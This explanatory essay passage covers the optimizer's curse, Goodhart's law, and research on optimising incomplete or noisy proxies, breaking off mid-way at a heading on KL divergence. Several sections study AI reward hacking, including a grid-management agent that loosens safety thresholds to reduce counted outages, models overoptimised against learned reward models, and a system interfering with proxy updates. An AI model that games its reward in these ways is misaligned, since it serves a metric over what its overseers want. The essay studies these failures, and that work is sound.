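The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the user would have expected without it, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the normal case, Smith and Winkler's revised estimate is αV + (1 − α)m, where m is the prior expectation and α, which here means the weight on the estimate, is

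α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

For the scholarship test, the squared ratio is 3 and α is 0.25. Multiplying a winning score of 6.5 by α gives an estimate of about 1.6, which is right on average.

The scores need correcting even though the test is unbiased. An unbiased test is right on average among pupils with the same amount of learning, but the district observes only scores, so it needs to know the average learning of pupils with a given score.

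The district can estimate α by testing the same pupils twice, provided the errors in the two scores are independent. The scores then share only the pupils' learning, so their correlation is Var(G)/Var(M), which equals α. In this example, it would be 0.25. The method misses any error that affects both scores. If neither test includes geometry, the scores may agree closely, and the estimate of α will be too high.

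### When the discount changes the choice

Shrinkage can change who ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one pupil scores 5 on the scholarship test and another scores 3 on a longer test with a noise variance of only 1. The estimates are 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the second pupil is the better choice. Without shrinkage, the district would tend to favour pupils who sat the noisier test.

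*The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, simulates a choice among 30 charities and shows how large this effect can be. The charities' true effects have a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half of the estimates have errors with a spread of 50 lives, and the other half, for "speculative" charities, have errors with a spread of 200. Choosing the highest estimate picks a speculative charity 93% of the time. In most runs, the non-speculative charity with the highest estimate would have been better, and always choosing that one saves nearly twice as many lives. Multiplying the speculative estimates by 0.2 and the others by 0.8 makes the choice between the two groups correct about 75% of the time and gives the best average result.

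The simulation assumes that speculative charities are no better on average than the others and that their true effects vary no more. If their true effects also varied four times as much, the same discount would apply to both groups.

The main practical difficulty is finding the right prior. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* warned that a poor prior may hide old mistakes, and the charity evaluator GiveWell gives similar difficulties as its reason for not correcting explicitly for the curse. According to titotal, GiveWell does multiply the measured benefit of treating children for worms by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Also applying a full correction for the curse would partly count the same problem twice.

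*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proposes a method that needs no prior. The user sets a minimum requirement and chooses the option that would still meet it under the largest error, measured in units of that option's typical error. For the two pupils above, the typical errors are about 1.7 and 1. If the requirement is 0, the first pupil would still meet it with an error of up to 2.9 units and the second with up to 3.0, so the second is chosen by a narrow margin. If the requirement is 1, the limits are 2.3 and 2.0, so the first is chosen. The choice therefore depends on the requirement, and the method does not forecast how much either pupil has learned.

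A user with many similar cases can estimate the prior from them with a hierarchical model. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions a paper on decision trees, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also used such a model. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A company with a large archive of comparable results is much better placed to do this than a district that awards one scholarship a year.

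### One marking error in a thousand

Now suppose that one paper in 1,000 also contains a marking error that adds 10 points, regardless of what the pupil has learned. Everything else stays the same.

| Pupils tested | Winner's score, normal noise | Winner's learning, normal noise | Winner's score, with rare errors | Winner's learning, with rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
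| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.62 | 9.1 | 0.7 |

With ten pupils, marking errors hardly matter, because there is only a 1% chance that any of the pupils has one. With 1,000 pupils, someone with a marking error wins about 61% of the time, and the winner has learned less on average than the winner among ten. The winner's average learning peaks at about 1.15, with around 150 pupils. If the district can only pick the top score, it would do better to test 150 pupils chosen at random than all 1,000.

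If it knows the frequency and size of the marking error, it can test everyone and correct their scores. By Bayes' rule, a pupil who scores 6.5 has about a 4% chance of having the error and expected learning of about 1.5. A pupil who scores 10 almost certainly has the error and has expected learning of about 0.01, whereas the ordinary correction of multiplying the score by a quarter would give 2.5. The right correction therefore ranks the pupil who scored 6.5 above the one who scored 10, a reversal that also occurs in Demski and Garrabrant's example of noise that is always +10 or −10.

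Much harder selection also helps. The winner's learning falls to about 0.5 at 3,000 pupils, but recovers to 0.75 at 10,000 and reaches 1.25 at 100,000. By then, about a hundred pupils have the same 10-point bonus and compete mainly with one another, so the winner again tends to be someone who has learned more. Few districts have 100,000 applicants for one scholarship, so this recovery would not help in practice, but it affects how to interpret the mathematical results on heavy tails.

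### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. The exponential distribution, in which each additional point makes a value rarer by the same factor, is the useful dividing line here. The normal curve has a lighter tail because that factor grows with each point.

An extremely high score requires high learning, a large error or some of each. When both have normal tails, a very high score usually comes from both, because two fairly unusual values are more likely to occur together than one extraordinary value alone. When the tails are heavy, it is more likely to come from a single extraordinary value, usually in whichever of the two has the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proves two theorems about this for an independent goal and error. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal has no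 upper limit, the average goal rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavier than the goal's by a wide enough margin, the average goal eventually returns to what a random pick would give.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove theorems about the correlation between metric and goal among the selected options. They use the term *weak* Goodhart when further optimisation is useless and *strong* Goodhart when it is harmful.

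In their example of the weak kind, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with an average of 0.2. Selecting the top 20% by score gives an average goal of 0.81, and so does selecting the top millionth. Once the threshold exceeds 1, every candidate needs some error to pass. Because the error is exponential, the amount by which a passing candidate exceeds the threshold is unrelated to their goal value, so above that point a higher score no longer indicates a higher goal value.

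The strong kind occurs if the error instead follows a power law, in which the probability of an error of size x falls in proportion to x^(−β) for some exponent β. A smaller β means a heavier tail. Under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs to pass the threshold, the further they are likely to exceed it if they do pass. Weak candidates need the largest errors, so the weak candidates who pass tend to have the highest scores. The correlation among the selected candidates therefore becomes negative, and for some exponents it falls as low as −0.5. The average goal rises at first and then falls back towards 0.5, the average of all candidates.

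A heavy tail is harmless if it belongs to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation approaches 1, so the metric improves as selection becomes stricter. They also state that the correlation turns negative as soon as the error's tail is heavier, which seems to be a mistake. Their theorem needs a certain constant to be positive, but with exponents of 5 for the goal and 4.5 for the error, the constant is about −0.15. It becomes positive only when the exponents differ by more than 1, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* requires the same margin.

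Even a large margin between the exponents may not matter until selection is very strong. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal's exponent is 7 and the error's is 3.5, but the metric is otherwise almost perfect. Strong Goodhart appears only when the user selects about one option in four million.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation across all options. The limit is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. For the scholarship test, the formula gives 173%, which is meaningless as a fraction. The formula also comes from cases with a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed error, and the constants for those cases appear to be wrong, since they imply errors about twelve times larger than the stated ratio allows. The rule gives a rough order of magnitude for a good metric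 with occasional huge errors, but it is not a reason to avoid selecting under normal noise.

The theorems describe the limit of extreme selection, so a district cannot use them to predict what will happen with 1,000 applicants. They correctly imply that extreme selection will succeed in the scholarship example with marking errors, where the errors have a light tail because none is much larger than 10 points. But the winner's learning still falls by more than half as the number of pupils rises from 150 to 3,000. A metric whose error has a heavy tail, on the other hand, may work well for every number of candidates that its user will ever see.

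### When the error depends on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the metric cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. A candidate with a higher goal value needs a smaller error in its favour to pass any threshold, so those who pass are at least as good on average as the rest. In this case, strong Goodhart means that stronger selection loses what moderate selection had gained.

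This protection disappears if the error depends on the goal. Suppose the test is exact except for pupils whose learning is below −1, whose scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero for every pupil. But an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a lucky weak pupil than from an extremely able one, so very hard selection picks pupils with learning of about −1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the worse an option is, the heavier the tail of its error. The average value of the goal then falls without limit as selection gets harder.

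Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence does not change the outcome when both tails are light. The example of the weak pupils shows that this cannot hold for every form of dependence, so it presumably applies only to the forms they model. Dependence is common in practice. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argued that people worry about Goodhart's law mainly because a metric that works in familiar conditions stops working in others, and independent noise does not behave that way. The post itself says that ambitious plans are likely to be harder to evaluate, which would make their errors larger.

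Limiting how far a system moves from its starting point may not solve the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score highly on a learned estimate of people's preferences, and usually add a penalty (the KL divergence) for behaving differently from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors in the estimate have light tails, relaxing the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful, but if they have heavy tails, some models can score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the original.

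### What ordinary data reveal about tails

The district can learn how large the errors usually are by marking papers twice, but it will learn much less about rare ones. In the scholarship example, adding the marking errors lowers the overall correlation between score and learning only from 0.50 to 0.49, a difference too small to detect in any ordinary validation study. Yet it cuts the winner's learning among 1,000 pupils by more than half.

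The district would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen papers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. More generally, if a check of N cases finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N. After a clean check of 300 papers, the error rate could still be one in 100, which is ten times the rate that caused the damage here.

The distribution of scores gives some further information only if the error is independent of the goal. In that case, a light upper tail in the scores means that neither the goal nor the error has a heavy upper tail. A heavy upper tail in the scores could come from exceptional candidates or from unusually large errors, and the user has to measure the goal among high scorers to find out which.

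El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that even when a score is capped, the discrepancy between the score and the true value can have a heavy tail if some options are disastrously bad. If pupils' bridge designs are marked out of 40, one that would collapse might get the same 35 as a sound one, and the discrepancy is then as large as the disaster.

A high correlation in a large sample gives little reassurance either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The metric underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the goal was 0.8 across 100,000 algorithms. The best algorithm had a goal value of 56,539, while the one that scored highest on the metric had only 986. They do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the top scorer can give a very bad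 result even when the correlation is 0.8.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The scholarship example supports their claim about the breaking point for users who have only ordinary data. They also argue that strong Goodhart is the plausible default under strong optimisation. That is harder to establish, because the same ignorance about the tails makes it difficult to show that they are heavy.

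A user who only selects learns most by checking the highest scorers. If the district tests 1,000 pupils and has the top ten papers marked again, it will almost certainly catch any marking error that could have decided the scholarship. Marking all the papers again would take a hundred times as much work. But the second marker must be able to see the error. If the 10 points come from a misprint in the official answer key, a second marking with the same key will produce the same score.

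## Checking what the metric leaves out

Marking the top papers again will not reveal that a test omits geometry. The omission can also do more harm than noise once schools act on the scores, because a school that wants higher marks can move lessons from geometry to topics the test covers.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem with a mathematical model. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies equally to a school or a company.

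### A model of an incomplete objective

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each *attribute* that the designer of the metric cares about. For a school, these might be pupils' skill in algebra, their skill in geometry and their interest in maths. A utility function U represents the goal. It converts the list into a single number for how good the state is, and that number rises whenever any attribute rises.

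A cost function c represents the limit on resources. It also rises with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. Once the available resources are in use, increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The attributes it leaves out are *unmentioned attributes*.

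The system starts from an initial state and changes the world continuously. It may take any route through feasible states, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value. The designer knows nothing else about how the system will behave.

The model contains no noise and nobody cheats, so anything that goes wrong is due to what the metric omits. It describes interventions, in which the system moves resources from one use to another. The theorems below do not apply to a district that only uses scores to choose among pupils, because doing so does not take lessons away from geometry.

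### Rewarding two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The constraint is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose A + B as their proxy.

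The site begins with high diversity and well-being, but the paper gives no starting numbers. Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses all the resources, and the system raises A and B equally while cutting C and D equally.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) | 12.8 | 18.8 |
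| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility peaks at 20, halfway through the table, and returns to its starting value at (7, 7, 1, 1). The final step raises the proxy by only 1% and lowers utility by nearly 2 units. Designers who watched only the proxy would see it improve at every step. Garrabrant's example of points in a ball follows the same pattern, as the highest possible score coincides with a goal value of zero.

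Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, because maximising the unweighted sum of any two ends at a utility of 14.1, which is below 16. But the same proxy would end with a gain if the site began in a worse state, such as (1, 1, 5, 5), with a utility of 12 and almost half its resources unused.

### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the state settles at some point, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose the state settled while diversity, which the proxy omits, was still above its lower bound. The system could then reduce diversity slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase ad revenue, which would raise the proxy. But the state can only settle where the proxy is at its maximum, so diversity cannot have been above its lower bound.

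The argument does not depend on how much anyone values diversity. The system cuts diversity because doing so frees up something the proxy rewards, even if only a little. The theorem describes only the final state, so it does not show how long the decline takes.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 reply to the paper, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the proof does not require utility to rise with every attribute, so it also covers a metric that shares no attribute with the goal. Suppose someone cares only about x but measures y because the two have moved together in the past. If x and y compete for resources, optimising y drives x to its minimum. This would explain why some correlations disappear when people start to rely on them.

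Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that pushing an attribute the metric omits to its minimum need not be a disaster. If the attribute takes many resources to provide and adds little value, the best available state may contain as little of it as possible. Whether the omission is harmful depends on how bad things are when the omitted attributes reach their minimums.

### When the loss has no limit

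According to the second theorem, whether an incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad depends on a condition Neth calls Compactness. A set is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Compactness holds if, ignoring the lower bounds, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and have a utility of at least u form a compact set for every utility level u. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction either breaks the cost constraint or makes the state bad. Given two technical assumptions, Compactness holds if each attribute's benefit per unit of cost keeps falling towards zero as the attribute increases.

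Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, unmentioned attribute and utility level u, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below when the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

To see why Compactness has this effect, consider the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, it contains a state, s*, where the proxy is highest. Reducing an unmentioned attribute slightly from its value at s* frees resources to increase one that the proxy includes. If the lower bound leaves room for this, the result is a feasible state with a higher proxy. Its utility must be below u, because s* has the highest proxy of any state in the set. As the system continues, it permanently raises the proxy above its value at s*, and utility then stays below u.

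For the other direction, suppose Compactness fails. Then the system can keep changing the attributes in some way forever without utility falling below a certain level, and someone could write a proxy that rewards this. Neth gives an example with two attributes, where x + y can be at most 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility as the unit of x did. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises utility, whatever the lower bounds are.

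Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommendation site as a case that meets the conditions of the second theorem, but it doesn't quite fit their model. The sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. Cutting diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them, so a system that optimises A + B gains nothing by doing it. Utility therefore ends at 14.1 even if the lower bounds are far below zero, which means the example shows overoptimisation but not unlimited loss.

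### How much depends on the lower bounds

Neth objects that the second theorem does not show when optimising a proxy will make things worse than they are now. He imagines a world with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can be negative. Utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone, and optimising it leads to about (4.25, 0).

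Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

Both starting points leave some resources unused. A system that used these first would raise utility from 6 to about 6.58 in one case and from 4 to 6 in the other before it began to cut beauty. The world that starts at (2, 2) would then lose most of its gain but still end slightly better off than it began.

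If beauty can fall to −1 instead of 0, the system ends at about (4.29, −1), with a utility of 3.29, which is worse than either start. If beauty can fall to −10, utility ends at about −5.7. Lowering the bound on beauty from 0 to −10 raises the proxy's final value only from 4.25 to 4.32, so nearly all of the extra loss comes from the lower bound. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem in much the same way, saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists.

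Neth also argues that Compactness excludes too much. It fails whenever utility has a lowest possible value, because every feasible state then has at least that utility, and the cost constraint alone allows attributes to fall without limit. If we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1, Compactness no longer holds, even though the new function ranks every state as before. The best state is the same, the proxy leads to the same corner, and people who start at (3, 3) still end up worse off.

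The theorem was designed to identify unlimited losses, which are impossible if utility has a floor, so the exclusion is unavoidable. But someone deciding whether to use a metric usually wants to know whether the result will be worse than the present state, and for that question Neth's criticism is right. Severe harm is also possible when utility is bounded. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) restricts the true reward to values between −1 and 1, and proves that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed proxy can do worse than one that acts with no information, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The proof makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome, or group of outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the others.

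### Whether the result will be worse than the present

Neth proposes two conditions that explain failure better. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest possible utility has at least one attribute missing from the proxy above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy pushes every missing attribute to its lower bound, so it cannot end in a best state when this condition holds.

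Minimal Balance does not hold where leaving out an attribute is harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, utility is x + 2y, neither attribute can be negative and the proxy omits x. The first unit of x uses up so much of the limit of 20, and adds so little utility, that the best state has x = 0. Maximising the proxy also sets x to 0, so it reaches the best state.

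*Actual Balance* holds if some attribute the proxy omits starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy must then leave utility lower than it was at the start. The condition holds for the world that starts at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it does not hold for the world that starts at (2, 2).

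Both conditions require less knowledge of utility than Compactness does. To apply Minimal Balance, we only need to know which states are best, and to apply Actual Balance, we only need to compare other states with the starting one. Rescaling utility to lie between 0 and 1 affects neither condition.

Neth describes a university department that judges its research by the number of papers published. At first this may help, but the department has limited time and eventually floods journals with variations of the same paper. Actual Balance holds if publishing only insignificant papers, however many, would be worse than what the department does today. That seems plausible, and we can judge it without putting a number on significance.

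Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The recommendation site fails it at (1, 1, 7, 7), even though optimising A + B ends in a loss. If only well-being fell to zero, the site could still reach (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), with a utility of 17.3, above the starting value of 16. The same is true of diversity. But optimising the proxy drives both to zero, and the best state without either has a utility of only 14.1. Because the attributes the proxy omits fall together, a loss is guaranteed if the start is better than every feasible state in which all of them are at their lower bounds.

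A user can apply this weaker condition as a check by imagining a state in which everything the metric omits is as low as it can go and everything it includes is as good as the resources then allow. If the present state is better, optimising the metric fully will do harm.

The check's warning applies to the end of the process, so the user may still do well to optimise part of the way. The check also doesn't show whether better measurement is worthwhile. To assess that, Neth defines two kinds of loss. The ideal loss is the best possible utility minus the utility reached by optimising the proxy, and the actual loss is the starting utility minus that same final value. In the world that starts at (2, 2), the actual loss is −0.25, a small gain, but the ideal loss is 2.4. Using the proxy there is better than doing nothing, and finding out how to optimise true utility would be better still if doing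 so used up less than 2.4 in utility.

### When a small step is safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's third theorem supports the cautious use of an incomplete metric. It relies on an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from spending a little more of the available resources on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ)

For the recommendation site, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to utility and 2sᵢ to cost, so its sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so moving a small amount of resources from diversity to revenue gains seven times as much utility as it loses. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no small transfer raises utility. At (7, 7, 1, 1), another small transfer in the same direction loses seven times as much utility as it gains.

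The theorem holds when the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them exactly as utility does when the other attributes stay at their current levels. Then, in some region around the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility. In the proof, resources move from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones, so the gain is proportional to the size of the step. The error from treating the sensitivities as constant is proportional to the square of the step size, so it is smaller than the gain when the step is small enough.

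The proxy A + B meets these requirements throughout the climb from (1, 1, 7, 7) to the peak at (5, 5, 5, 5), because A and B have the highest sensitivities until then. At the peak all four sensitivities are equal, so no pair is the most sensitive and the guarantee no longer holds.

Each of the theorem's conditions matters. If the designers had chosen C + D at the start, utility would have fallen from the first step. Even gentle optimisation of an incomplete metric is therefore reliable only if the metric covers what is most worth improving at the moment, which may not be what is easiest to measure. The designers of the recommendation site were lucky that revenue, the easiest attribute to measure, was also in short supply.

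A system is *efficient* if it never changes an attribute more than it must to reach a given value of the proxy. Without this condition, a system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who has to guard against the worst such system can do no better than switch it off immediately. Real organisations routinely waste resources, so efficiency is a stronger assumption than it sounds.

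The safe region also shrinks as utility approaches its peak. If A and B start at 1 and rise together, the system can raise them almost to 7 before utility falls below its starting value. If they start at 4, the limit is about 5.8. A manager who checks once a year may therefore do no harm while there is plenty to improve, but overshoot once there is little left to improve.

### Updating the proxy or fixing the other attributes

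Since the guarantee is local, the designer can renew it by regularly working out which attributes are now most sensitive and giving the system a new proxy that contains them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps improving if the system moves slowly enough to stay within the safe region between updates. The system must also not interfere when the designer changes the proxy.

The improvement can stop before the best state. Suppose the recommendation site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and increases revenue and engagement only by cutting well-being, which efficiency allows. At about (4.12, 4.12, 7, 4.12), revenue, engagement and well-being are equally sensitive, so no two attributes stand out as the most sensitive and the guarantee no longer applies. Utility is then 19.4, and the site still has more diversity than is ideal.

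A different remedy is to stop the system from changing any unmentioned attribute. If the proxy weights the mentioned attributes the same way utility does, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But the system may then be unable to improve the proxy. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the site has no spare resources, so it cannot raise A + B without cutting something else. If it starts at (1, 1, 5, 5), it can use its spare resources to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state.

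The two remedies work best together. At each update, the proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system keeps all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the designers could first choose revenue and diversity, and the system would move each to 5, raising utility to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being would then raise utility to 20.

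### Neth's objection to the remedies

Neth replies that these remedies presuppose abilities the designer lacked to begin with. Different attributes matter in different states, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. The designer must also know the true utility to work out the sensitivities. And it's hard to see how anyone could keep an attribute fixed without being able to measure it. A designer who could do all this, Neth argues, would hardly need a proxy. He adds that the proof of convergence to the best state relies on Compactness, which rules out utilities with a lowest value.

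The last point seems the least serious, because the argument for the local guarantee does not use Compactness. The objection about measurement is much stronger, but it applies more to some attributes than to others. The site's designers could probably survey the diversity of its content once a year, even if they couldn't measure it for every recommendation. That would be enough to decide whether to include diversity in the next year's proxy. Choosing the attributes also requires only a ranking of sensitivities, and people can often tell which of two things is in shorter supply without measuring either.

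If nobody can measure community well-being even occasionally, updating the proxy will not protect it. Neth prefers to stop optimising when things get worse. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving or worsening overall, though he admits that even this can be hard to judge. Marklund and colleagues favour continual updating over a proxy fixed in advance, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

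Because lower bounds matter, raising them could be a simpler form of protection. If the recommendation site could guarantee that neither C nor D ever fell below 1, optimising A + B would end at a utility of 16, the same as at the start. With a floor of 3, it would end at 18.8. The designers would only have to know whether diversity was above the floor, not its exact level. This still requires measurement, but often a much easier kind, and it will not help with an attribute that nobody can observe.

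### Including everything but weighting it wrongly

Measuring more attributes does not solve the problem by itself, because the metric must also reflect how much each one matters. Suppose the site's designers measure all four attributes but give A and B twice the weight of C and D. The site then ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19.0. That is close to the best possible, so a moderate error in the weights does little harm here. If A and B have seven times the weight, the site ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), with a utility of 16 and no gain over the start. At ten times the weight, utility ends at 15.5, which is almost as bad as leaving C and D out.

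Neth pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off differently from utility. If the feasible states are bounded, maximising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. They prove that for any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads to it, so the worst result is as bad as the worst point on the frontier.

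One such point for the recommendation site is (10, 0, 0, 0), where revenue is at its maximum and everything else is zero. Its utility is 10, well below the 14.1 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being. A proxy that leads there would have to rise with all four attributes, but very little with small amounts of anything except revenue. Cross and colleagues give a similar example, in which a restaurant tracks the number of meals and customers' satisfaction but ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

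They prove that bad proxies exist but, as they acknowledge, not that anyone is likely to choose one. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies people or training processes tend to produce. They also find that a proxy that includes every attribute can lead to the worst feasible state only if the set of feasible states has a rather unnatural shape. For the recommendation site, optimisation can't end at (0, 0, 0, 0), because any increase from there would raise the proxy. Including an attribute with a rough weight gives some protection if the weight is roughly the right size.

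### What competes with the tested topics

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records concerns that the model's conditions are not very transparent and may not apply to current real-world settings. A school district, for example, could not write down its utility or cost function, but it can still use the model to decide which omissions to worry about.

The district would begin by listing what it wants from mathematics lessons, whether or not it can measure each item. Suppose the list is arithmetic, algebra, geometry and an interest in the subject, and the test covers only the first two. The district would then ask whether the omitted items compete with the tested ones for the same resources. Geometry does, because it takes lesson time away from algebra. Interest in the subject may not. If pupils who enjoy mathematics also learn algebra faster, a school that wants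 higher scores has some reason to encourage that enjoyment. The model assumes that improving each attribute takes separate resources, so it may exaggerate the risk that schools will neglect an untested attribute that helps to raise scores. But repetitive drill could raise scores while reducing interest, so the district should ask teachers which is happening.

The district should then consider how far the teaching of each competing topic could fall. If the timetable requires one geometry lesson a week, geometry keeps that lesson, although a teacher could use it to revise algebra. If there is no such rule, geometry could disappear, and the district should ask whether it would be satisfied with pupils who were excellent at algebra but knew no geometry. If it wouldn't, it can add geometry to the test, enforce a weekly geometry lesson or put less pressure on the scores.

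Some omissions from a metric are hard to notice because losing the omitted thing looks like success. Marklund and colleagues imagine a software agent that manages an electricity grid and earns a reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces outages but leaves the grid more exposed to a serious blackout. A designer listing desirable outcomes might easily omit protective shutdowns, since in normal times they look like failures. To find such omissions, the designer has to ask what the current arrangement prevents as well as what it produces.

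## Deciding how far to optimise and when to stop

A simpler metric that leaves out part of the goal is very rarely safe to optimise indefinitely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a metric *hackable* if some change in behaviour raises the metric but serves the goal less well, and *unhackable* otherwise.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. Suppose the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean, and the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. This metric is unhackable because a higher score never comes with fewer clean rooms. A score of 2 means two or three clean rooms, a score of 1 means one or two, and a score of 0 means none or one. If the owner rewards only the attic, the metric is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

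The first metric also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen averages 0 on the metric and 1 on the goal. If it instead cleans the attic on half the days and does nothing on the others, it averages 0.5 on both, which raises its metric score but halves its score on the goal.

The same thing happens in general because average reward is a linear function of how often a system takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank behaviour differently, some change in behaviour always raises one and lowers the other, and a system that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all *policies* (rules for choosing actions, including random ones), a metric is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Considering only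 policies that score close to the maximum does not help. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable metric that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it shows that a harmful change exists, but not that optimisation will find it. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. Under that definition, a metric for washing dishes counts as hackable partly because a robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, which isn't a practical concern. Still, the result means that a user usually can't make a metric safe by design alone, and has to limit either the available options or the optimisation.

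### An experiment with a known goal

AI developers had often seen language models get worse as they optimised them against a *reward model*, a learned estimate of people's preferences that serves as the metric. Measuring this carefully would have required many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the goal.

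Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher on the proxy. With both methods, the average gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

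### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

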